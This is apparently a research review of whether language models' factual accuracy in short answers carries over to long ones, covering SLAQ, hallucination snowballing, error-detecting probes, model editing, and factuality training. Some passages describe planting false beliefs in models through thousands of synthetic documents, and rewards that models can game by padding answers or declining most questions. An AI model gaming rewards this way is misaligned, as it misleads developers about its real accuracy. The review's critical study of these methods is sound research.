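Even correlations of 0.9 wouldn't show that better short answers *caused* better long ones, because larger models tend to do better at both. In HalluLens, for example, the larger Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen models beat smaller models from the same family on both correct short answers and long-form precision. Fine-tuning a small model on short questions doesn't make it larger, so a developer would have no reason to expect the same gains in long answers.

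Larger models don't always do better on both short and long benchmarks. Mistral Nemo and Claude 3 Sonnet each got more short questions right than the smaller model from the same developer, but each had lower long-form precision. Comparing only models of the same size and generation would remove some of the confounding, but usually leaves too few models for a useful correlation.

Search makes the comparison harder still because it narrows the gaps between models. In FACTS, closed-book scores ranged from 16% to 76%, while scores with search ranged only from 60% to 84%. The two tests use different questions, but models with poor recall clearly got much closer to the leaders once they could look things up. The top models are even closer on BrowseComp, where the four with scores in the Astra announcement lie between 87.4% and 91.5%. When scores on a short test are this close, small differences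 in settings can change the ranking, and a low correlation with scores on long reports would be weak evidence that the underlying skills are unrelated.

A model's published score can include answers from another model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 for its index of general ability, Anthropic's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis included those answers in Fable 5's score. If safeguards do this more often on one test than on another, a gap between the two scores may have nothing to do with the length of the answers.

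## Experiments that ask for the same facts in short and long answers

Models may rank differently on a short benchmark and a long one just because the two contain different questions. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, avoided this problem by asking each model for the same 3,000 facts in both formats. They call the test SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering).

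### SLAQ

The researchers started with 600 Wikipedia articles in 15 subject areas, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed. OpenAI's o3-mini read each article and wrote five short questions about it and one long question asking for all five facts. The researchers then checked every item by hand and found errors in about 2%.

Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters had to answer each short question in one sentence and each long question with only the information requested. A "long" answer is therefore about a paragraph, much shorter than many biographies. The long question specifies which facts to give, so a model can't raise its score by writing about whatever it knows best, and choice of content can't cause a gap between the formats.

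A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each fact as correct or incorrect in each format. Let *S<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if the short answer about fact *k* is correct and 0 if not, and let *L<sub>k</sub>* be the same for the long answer. The agreement score over *N* facts is the share with matching labels:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[S_k=L_k].$$

A second score, signed agreement, counts a fact as +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ. Here are both scores for five questions about the invented chemist Ilse Brandvik:

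| Fact | Short answer | Long answer | Agreement | Signed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Right | Right | 1 | +1 |
| City where she studied | Right | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Year she founded her institute | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Botanist she met | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Year of death | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Score | 60% | 40% | 80% | 0 |

Two wrong answers agree even if they are different wrong answers. A model that knew nothing would have an agreement score of 100%.

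Most of the 16 models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in each format. All but the two smallest were more accurate on the short questions. Agreement was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model, and signed agreement was negative for all of them, ranging from −0.01 to −0.51.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues present the negative signed scores as their most important finding, but these scores contain no information about agreement. For any fact, the signed score equals *S<sub>k</sub>* + *L<sub>k</sub>* − 1, so the average is always short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 1, as in the table (0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0). A negative average only means that the model's two accuracy figures average less than 50%.

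The two scores together suggest that consistency improves with model size, although the team concludes from the narrow range of agreement scores that it does not. At 75% agreement, a signed score of −0.01 means that a model gets 37% of facts right in both formats and 38% wrong in both. A signed score of −0.51 means 12% right in both and 63% wrong in both. Suppose that each of these models gets another 15% of facts right only in the short answer and 10% right only in the long one. Of the facts it gets right in the short answer, the stronger model then also gets 37 out of 52 (71%) right in the long one, and the weaker model gets 12 out of 27 (44%). This share measures how often a correct short answer stays correct in a longer one, and it can rise a lot while the agreement score stays the same.

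Some of the mismatches are probably marking errors. The judge's marks matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If its errors in the two formats are independent, a perfectly consistent model would score only about 88% for consistency, and a measured score of 75% would correspond to a true consistency of about 83%.

Random sampling didn't cause SLAQ's mismatches, since each model always chose its most probable next token. But a change of wording can affect whether a model answers correctly, even when both answers are short. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model trained on plain statements of countries' capitals could complete such statements almost perfectly. When the request took the form of a list, the model got none right, even after four times as much training. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*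 (2026) studied values rather than facts, comparing those that five small models expressed in short and long answers. The correlation was weak, but it was similarly weak between two kinds of long answer. To tell how many of SLAQ's mismatches are due to length, we would also need to know how often the same models contradict themselves across two short versions of a question.

### Question order and runs of errors

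In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact listed in the question to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes it progressively harder for a model to recall the facts.

However, the first and fifth questions ask for different facts. Someone writing five questions from an article may well start with what the subject is known for and end with a minor detail, which would be harder even if asked alone. The overall scores are some evidence of this. If the five questions were equally hard when asked alone, and no harder alone than when placed first in a list, average short accuracy would be at least 51%, but most models scored between 30% and 50%. Asking the same five questions in shuffled order would show how much of the drop is due to order. Omissions could also contribute, because SLAQ has no separate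 grade for them and presumably marks a skipped question as wrong.

Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct answers in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy was 24%, compared with 45% otherwise. The team calls this momentum and suggests that errors lead to further errors.

The same pattern would appear if some topics were harder than others, even if no answer affected the next. For example, a model might get 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half.

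| Just before the current fact | SLAQ: current fact correct | Imaginary model: current fact correct |
|---|---|---|
| No run of correct answers | 30% | 33% |
| Four correct answers | 57% | 60% |
| No run of wrong answers | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong answers | 24% | 24% |

The imaginary model comes within five points of every SLAQ figure, although none of its mistakes causes another. If it gets three answers in a row wrong, the topic is probably a hard one. SLAQ deliberately mixes famous and obscure subjects, so we should expect large differences between topics.

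An older experiment better supports the idea that one error leads to another. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation containing at least one false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models evidently made false claims to support answers they had already given, which the team calls snowballing.

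The model's own earlier text seems to cause this mismatch between formats. But recognising that a claim is false is easier than recalling the right fact. The models also tended to get these questions wrong, so the results don't show how common snowballing is in ordinary long answers.

### Why longer answers contain more errors

Jerry Wei and colleagues had seen precision fall in longer outputs but had not varied length systematically. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

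The checker looked for each claim on Wikipedia first and searched Google only if Wikipedia didn't support it. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore. The remaining 11% is higher than the error rate in most of the biographies. If the checker wrongly rejects obscure facts more often than well-known ones, those mistakes could account for part of the four-point fall.

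The team then tested three explanations on biographies. To see whether early errors cause later ones, they altered the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The alterations lowered precision in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2% after an altered sentence and 90.8% after the original.

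However, a wrong birth date is unlikely to change what a model writes next. Getting the person's profession wrong, or confusing them with a namesake, might cause more errors later in the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how well an error in one claim predicted errors in later claims of the same biography. The correlation was about 0.1 for the next claim and close to zero after that. They compared each claim with the average for its own biography, so a biography that is bad throughout doesn't create a correlation, whereas a hard topic does in SLAQ's runs. Even 0.1 may overstate the effect of one mistake on the next, because one wrong sentence can produce two adjacent wrong claims.

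To test the effect of context length, the team asked for a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career, and scored only the career section. Lengthening the early-life section from about 100 words to about 400 barely changed precision in the career section, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the personal-life section came first, precision rose slightly as that section grew.

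The third explanation is that a model gives its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion. They had GPT-4o write either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same parts at the same total length. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when the model wrote about two parts. For early life and personal life, for example, it was 85.4%, compared with 82.5% when the model wrote about one part. They conclude that exhaustion is the main cause of the decline.

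In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrote that he was elevated to that position in 2009. Zhao and colleagues give the 2009 date as an example of the inaccurate details that longer answers add. But the shorter answer had already dated the appointment, so the model seems to have given two different answers about one fact, much like a mismatch in SLAQ.

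Short questions about the false claims near the end of long biographies would test exhaustion (the model running out of facts it knows) more directly. If GPT-4o also gets those questions wrong, its short and long answers could agree on most of the same facts even though precision falls with length. A model that learned more obscure facts would then improve most in the later parts of its long answers.

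Running out of familiar facts is unlikely to explain every late error. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joonho Yang and colleagues, which found that errors in summaries of long documents occur more often near the end. A model writing a summary is given the document, so it doesn't depend on remembered facts. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that unsupported claims can increase without much change in models' judgements of what they know. If models were simply running out of familiar facts, and could tell, those judgements should change too.

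### Do larger models lose their advantage?

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that larger models' mistakes snowball faster. The study estimates how the chance of an unsupported claim changes from the start of an answer to the end in 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On an expanded set of LongFact prompts, this chance rises by 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model and by 153% for the largest.

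These are relative increases from very different starting points. The smallest model's error rate rises from 63% to about 72%, and the largest model's rises from 11% to about 28%. The largest model therefore keeps most of its lead, which shrinks from 52 points at the start of the answer to about 44 at the end. Part of this loss may be due to exhaustion, since the claims at the end concern different facts from those at the start.

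Chakrabarti also finds that a claim is 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported when it follows an unsupported claim as when it follows a supported one, depending on the size of the model. To reduce the influence of topic difficulty, Chakrabarti then used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the range fell to 1.08–1.71. This only partly controls for difficulty, because an answer with one unsupported claim out of 30 is included along with an answer with 20.

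In another experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust a weaker model's word choices after an error. The adjustment made words less likely when the two models disagreed about them by an unusually large amount. It cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti takes this as proof that errors cause more errors, but the stronger model supplied information at every adjusted step, and that alone could have prevented errors the weaker model would have made anyway. GPT-4o's behaviour after an altered first sentence tests more directly whether a false statement causes later ones, and there the effect was close to zero.

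### Uncertainty and error detectors

SLAQ can't show whether a model that declines a question asked alone is also cautious about that fact in a longer answer. UNCLE, a benchmark that Ruihan Yang and colleagues released in 2025, pairs short and long questions to study how models express uncertainty, but according to Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, it analyses the two formats separately. Researchers would have to match the answers fact by fact. For example, if a model says it doesn't know when Brandvik founded her institute, they would check whether it omits the date from her biography, qualifies it, or states a year with confidence. This would directly test the prediction that training a model to decline short questions can leave its long answers unchanged.

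Error detectors can also work in one format and fail in another. Many are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels after searching the web. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

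A simple probe for detecting hallucinations scored an AUC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen supported item, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71 when adapted to long text.

Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did worse on long text, where their AUC was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long text. Length may not be the only reason, because the short training data consisted of trivia questions with one label per answer, while the long data covered medicine, law, citations and many other subjects. Still, a developer who tests a detector only on trivia could easily overestimate how well it will work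 on a legal analysis.

Chakrabarti's results suggest one reason for the difference. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for errors that came straight after another error than for the first error in a run. The models' answers varied less at that point, so the method had less to detect. An answer with a single claim can contain only a first error, so a test of short answers would never include the errors that are harder to detect.

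Training probes on long text evidently works. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed as well as methods that sample many answers, while using as little as a hundredth of the computation.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues studied why the same fact comes out right in one format and wrong in the other. They switched off parts of four small Qwen models one at a time and recorded how much each part contributed to an answer. The short and long answers relied on more of the same parts when both were right than when only one was. A classifier could use this difference to tell the two cases apart, with an accuracy of up to 78% according to the paper's abstract and 76% according to its results section. Guessing would give 50%.

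This doesn't establish that using different parts of the model causes the mismatch. When one answer is wrong, the model is often producing different words, and it may use different parts for that reason alone.

### Evidence on the strongest models

The models in SLAQ were small when the test came out, and GPT-4o is now more than two years old. Nobody appears to have published a similar fact-by-fact comparison for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. These models get far more short questions right than SLAQ's models did, so much less of the agreement between their short and long answers should come from both being wrong. We can't infer from SLAQ how many of the facts they get right in short answers they would get wrong in long ones.

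A study of somewhat newer models suggests that the problem persists. According to Search Engine Journal, the models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts tested when asked directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. The researchers attributed more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failures of recall rather than missing knowledge. Reversing the order of two related things in a question could alone cause a failure. The study varied the form of the question, not the length of the answer, but a model that recalls a fact for one form of question and not another could also recall it in a short answer and not in a biography.

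Cost probably does not explain the lack of a newer comparison. SLAQ requires only 3,600 fairly short replies from each model, and generating its questions and reference answers with o3-mini cost $18.57.

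## Experiments that teach a model individual facts

When a model gets a fact right in a short answer but wrong in a long one, we usually don't know how it learned the fact or whether learning it better would have helped. Researchers can control how a model learns a fact by teaching the fact themselves. They choose something the model doesn't already believe, teach it, confirm with a short test that the model learned it, and then check whether it appears in the model's longer writing. Training that rewards factuality in general gives them less control because it changes many answers at once.

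### Editing one fact

Model editing is the most direct way to change a fact in a model. Methods such as ROME calculate a small change to the model's weights that makes it complete one sentence differently, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Rome". The usual tests use only the model's next few words to check whether the edit worked, survives rewording, carries over to simple implications and leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

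In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write two articles for each edit, one about the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and one about something closely connected to it, such as the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower. The prompts listed details to include, such as the city and the architect. The model wrote each article without seeing the other, so the two could contradict each other.

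Students used seven-point scales to rate whether each article in a small set reflected the edit, kept other facts correct, avoided contradictions, stayed on topic and read naturally. The team then trained a classifier, partly on ratings by GPT-4, to score many more articles.

In Llama 2 7B's articles about the edited subject, ROME raised the average rating for reflecting the edit from 2.2 to 5.4 but lowered the rating for keeping other facts correct from 3.5 to 1.9. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, raised the edit rating only to 4.7 but left the rating for other facts almost unchanged at 3.4. One edited model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod, and in the next sentence that Apple did. Another edit changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia, and the model then described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s.

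Scores on the short tests barely predicted these ratings. Their correlations were between 0.10 and 0.17 with the edit rating, and between −0.08 and 0.05 with factual and internal consistency. The true relationships may be somewhat stronger, because the student raters agreed only weakly (0.35, where 1 is perfect) and the classifier's ratings are also noisy. Which other facts *should* change after a false edit is also unclear, since an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should perhaps move the Champ de Mars there too.

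### What happens after the right answer

In a later study, *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that many edits fail within a single sentence. The usual test supplies the correct preceding tokens each time the model predicts the next one, so an early mistake can't affect later words. It also ignores anything the model writes beyond the length of the expected answer. Editing methods score about 96% on this test. But when the team used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers and then let it answer normally, the edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time on average.

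Much of the difference came from what the models wrote after the right answer. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model gave the expected answer, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". With Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate was 95% when the team cut answers off at the expected length and 48% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Part of this drop may be because a question without instructions gives a model little indication of when to stop. With task instructions in the prompt, the drop was smaller, from 78% to 56%.

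These results suggest that Rosati and colleagues' short tests were poor predictors partly because they didn't measure even short-answer accuracy well. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after testing edits with negated statements and true-or-false questions, and argues that editing methods often succeed through shortcuts. *ScEdit* (2025) tested edits in how-to instructions and found that ROME scored well on individual tokens but less well on the whole text.

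Newer editing research tests longer outputs, but often without checking individual claims. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) and *ManiEdit* (2026) both compare the output with a reference text. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. A biography of Ilse Brandvik with only the founding year wrong would still match the reference almost perfectly.

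In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate fell to about 9% after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Gentler updates can cause damage that is harder to notice. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) describes a model that answered multiple-choice questions just as well after 1,000 updates but was substantially worse at judging which retrieved document to believe. An agent that relies on search could therefore become less reliable while its short-answer score stayed the same.

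### Practising a way of asking

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* describes an experiment designed to separate learning facts from learning how to retrieve them. The experiment produced the model mentioned earlier, which could complete statements about capitals but not list entries. The paper calls each way of eliciting the same fact a request form, such as "The capital of X is" or the list entry "- Capital of X:".

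The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of invented countries. The first stage presented the facts to one copy only as statements, and to the other in five forms: a statement, a label followed by a colon, a question, a dialogue and a command. In the second stage, both copies learned a different set of capitals from identical statements. Both then correctly completed more than 99% of the tested statements about the new capitals. On the list form, which was not in either copy's training data, the copy trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%.

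The researchers also varied what the model practised in the first stage:

| Practice before learning the new capitals | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Five forms, correct capitals | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| One form, wrong capitals | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Two forms, currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% |

For the wrong-capitals row, the model practised on countries that were each paired with another country's capital. This could not teach it any true capitals, but it did show it that a capital belongs after the colon, which it could then apply to capitals it learned later. The lower scores in this row don't show how much harm the wrong answers did, because this model also practised fewer forms.

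Experiments on the model's internal activity support this explanation. The researchers recorded the model's internal state just before it answered a statement request, then copied that state into a failing list request, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96%. Accuracy was still 95% when the copied state came from a statement about a different country's capital or about a currency. Those states can't have supplied the missing capital, so the model must already have stored it.

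Practice helped much less with prompts that shared little wording with the practised ones. Accuracy on "X's capital is" rose only from 4% to 17%. Practising short questions therefore may not make a fact available everywhere in a long answer. The experiment tested completions of only a few tokens, so it doesn't show whether the model would include the capital in an article about the country. A model that learned its facts as statements might even recall them more easily in the sentences of such an article than in a list.

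### Question-answer pairs and documents

Evidence from larger models is more favourable to transfer. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, varying the format of both the training text and the test. Training on question-answer pairs worked better than training on Wikipedia-style articles, even when the test was to fill a gap or finish a sentence in such an article. Training on articles did little to help the models answer direct questions. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024 answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

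So training on short answers can help a model put the right fact into longer text. But in these tests, someone had written the rest of the article and chosen where the fact belonged. The model did not have to write accurate sentences around the fact or decide whether to mention it.

The models were also poor at using taught facts in multi-step reasoning, even facts they could state when asked directly. The team included only problems that a model solved in all five attempts when the prompt supplied the information, so the problems themselves were not too hard.

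Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had more success by training on many varied documents. They taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. One fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that used the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven.

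The trained models consistently used the false facts in such tasks, except the most absurd ones, such as a new law of gravity. AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, mostly failed. Models trained on paraphrases of one description also generalised less well than those trained on varied documents, so variety seems to matter as well as repetition.

The scores probably overstate how reliably a taught fact would appear in a long answer. A judge decided whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the team left out ambiguous responses, so an article that never mentioned the baking temperature might not have counted. The judge also did not check the other claims in a response.

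This kind of training can also make a model mention the new fact where it doesn't belong. One model that had learned a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web text and marking the training documents with a special prefix reduced the problem, but the models still mentioned the subjects they had been taught somewhat more often than before.

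### When short answers shorten everything

Teaching facts through short answers can damage long answers on every subject. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three models with about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question-answer pairs, separately for engineering and for biomedicine. The models learned some of the new facts, answering about 15 percentage points more of the test questions correctly on average. But they did much worse on general benchmarks that required them to write an answer:

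| Benchmark | Average change in score (points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | −0.4 | – | – |

Scores on the four writing benchmarks fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores never changed by more than three points for any model and subject. The team scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options, so the models did not have to write anything. Much of their knowledge evidently remained, but they had become much worse at producing full answers.

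The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models had started to answer everything in a similar style. For example, one prompt asked for a letter in all lower case urging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words. After fine-tuning, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election," which is too short for a letter and begins with a capital. Across 60 trained models, those whose answers shrank most also tended to lose the most accuracy.

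The remedy is to remind the model how it used to answer. Before training, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, and the team saves its answers. During training, the model learns the new facts while a second term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces, penalises it for departing from its old predictions:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on new facts}+0.25\times\text{average of }D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

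Here *p*₀ is the original model's set of probabilities for the next token at a given point in a saved answer, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the trained model's set at the same point. The divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more.

With this penalty, the average decline across all five benchmarks shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, while the models learned as many new facts as before. Applying the penalty to text that the model had generated without any instruction left an average loss of 14 points on IFEval, compared with 3 points for the model's answers to instructions. Replaying answers from an existing dataset instead of the model's own answers also preserved less general ability.

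Answer length explains only part of the loss. Models that replayed the dataset's answers still wrote MATH-500 answers of the original length but lost 4.3 points, while models trained with the full method lost 0.2.

None of these benchmarks measures factual precision, which favors short answers and so could rise as answers get shorter. A developer who checked only short-answer accuracy and factual precision could therefore miss the damage.

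### Larger models and real facts

The request-form experiments used models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, but size was not the only factor in the results. Without practice, Pythia-1.4B got 4% of the list entries right, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60%, probably because it had learned more about such lists before the experiment. Current assistants have been trained on far more kinds of request, so they are unlikely to fail completely on a simple list, but they could still have subtler failures of recall.

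Slocum and colleagues trained models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on documents to teach them false facts, and the larger models adopted the facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones. This makes it less likely that taught facts stay tied to one format in large models, at least when the training text is varied. Shi and colleagues did not test whether training on short answers would damage a larger model's writing as badly. Their training runs were brief and contained only short factual answers unless they added replay, whereas developers of commercial assistants usually train on a broad mixture of tasks.

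Invented facts are useful because the model can't have learned them earlier, but they are unlike most facts a model learns. In the capitals experiment, each new fact appeared about eleven times in training, always in the same wording. A well-known real fact appears in many wordings and alongside related facts, which should make it easier to recall in different settings. The obscure facts in SimpleQA may be closer to the invented capitals, since they may also appear only a few times in training data. False edits conflict with other things the model has learned, so some of the contradictions in Rosati and colleagues' articles might not occur if the new fact were true.

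Researchers could test this more directly by teaching a large current model several hundred real facts that it lacks, using only short questions and answers. They would confirm that it had learned them, then ask both the trained model and a copy without this training for biographies that should include those facts. They would count how often each fact was correct, incorrect or missing, and check the biographies' other claims. If the trained model stated more of the new facts correctly but made more mistakes elsewhere, its biographies could be less accurate overall even though it had learned every fact.

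## Experiments that train models to be more factual

Developers usually reward a model for factual answers in general rather than teaching it one fact at a time. They use short questions with known answers or long answers that software has checked claim by claim. A model's long-form score can then rise because it recalls more facts, leaves out doubtful ones, or just writes less. These experiments test most directly whether gains from training carry over to other tasks, but their headline scores usually mix these three effects.

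### Five ways to reward factuality

Amatya and colleagues compared five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Two of the methods, KnowRL and FAITH, train the model on short questions. KnowRL rewards correct answers and, to a lesser extent, declining to answer. It also rewards using the required format and making accurate statements in the written reasoning. FAITH samples several answers to each training question and uses their agreement to estimate whether the model knows the fact. It adds this estimate to the prompt and gives a reward between −2 and +2 that depends on it, so the model can be rewarded for declining an unfamiliar question.

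FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO train models on long answers. FLAME first trains the model to imitate its own answers to factual requests, because imitating unfamiliar facts may teach it to make things up. It then trains the model to prefer the answer with higher factual precision in each pair. FactAlign labels an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and also labels individual sentences.

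FactGRPO uses reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu R_{\text{rel}}.$$

*S* and *T* again count supported claims and all claims, and *R*<sub>rel</sub> is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. In the main published version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1. If a biography has 6 supported claims out of 9, the first term is 6/10, or 0.60. Adding 20 true statements about the person's profession raises it to 26/30, or 0.87. If the judge then prefers the original model's answer because of the padding, this lowers the reward by only 0.1.

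### Results on a single model

These are the main results on the two short and two long tests:

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported claims | General instructions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% |
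| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% |

No method did significantly better than the untrained model on either short test, so the experiment can't show whether a gain in short-answer accuracy would carry over to long answers. FAITH and FactGRPO scored higher than the untrained model on SimpleQA, but they guessed a great deal. FAITH gave 15 more correct answers and about 800 more wrong ones, while FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones.

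On the long tests, only two gains were significant, and both appeared only after the team removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision improved on biographies, which contained less than one claim on average, and FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies rose by 1.7 points.

Training on short questions can ruin long answers. After FAITH training, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. This happened in the supervised stage, when the model imitated brief reference answers from question-answering datasets, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse it. Shi and colleagues saw similar but milder damage when they taught models facts through short answers.

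KnowRL's biography precision fell from 35.1% to 28.1%, and the timing suggests that the supervised stage caused the drop, not the rewards for short answers. Precision had already fallen to 27.0% after the supervised stage, before the model received any rewards. In all the methods that Amatya and colleagues could split into stages, the reward or preference stage changed accuracy on the short tests by at most 0.7 points and long-form precision by less than three points.

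Answers with more true but irrelevant claims received higher FactGRPO rewards, but it is less clear that training made the model write more of them. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, the lowest share for any method that still produced full-length answers. The evidence of a problem is stronger on general instructions, where removing these claims lowered the FactGRPO model's precision by 2.6 points more than it lowered the untrained model's.

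These results are weak evidence of what the methods could achieve with more training. The team ran each method once, on one model, and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. FactGRPO's average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 during training, and the FLAME-trained model's answers scored lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model's answers did. We shouldn't expect training that hardly raises its own reward to improve scores on other tests.

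### The published gains

Amatya and colleagues also repeated each method in something close to its original setting. Most of the gains were much smaller than the published ones:

| Method and measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, precision on general instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FLAME, biography FActScore compared with ordinary preference training | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
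| FactAlign, change in F1@100 for a 2-billion-parameter model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy over attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FAITH, change in precision on questions the model seems to know | +1.2 | +0.3 |

KnowRL's gain reproduced best, but the model only became more cautious. The version that KnowRL's developers released declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its score rose because two correct answers out of 35 attempts is a higher rate than nine out of 449.

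The repeats of FactAlign and FAITH left out parts of the original methods. FactAlign mixed in general training data, and its own test without that data also showed no gain. FAITH's full system ends by correcting answers using retrieved text, and its published gain with that step averaged about ten points.

FactAlign's released 8-billion-parameter model gives the best evidence of a gain that didn't come from saying less. In the paired comparison that showed its 2.7-point gain, the number of claims per answer stayed near 46, while supported claims rose by 6% and unsupported claims fell by 19%. The model seems to have replaced some false claims with true ones, although it may have done so by choosing easier facts.

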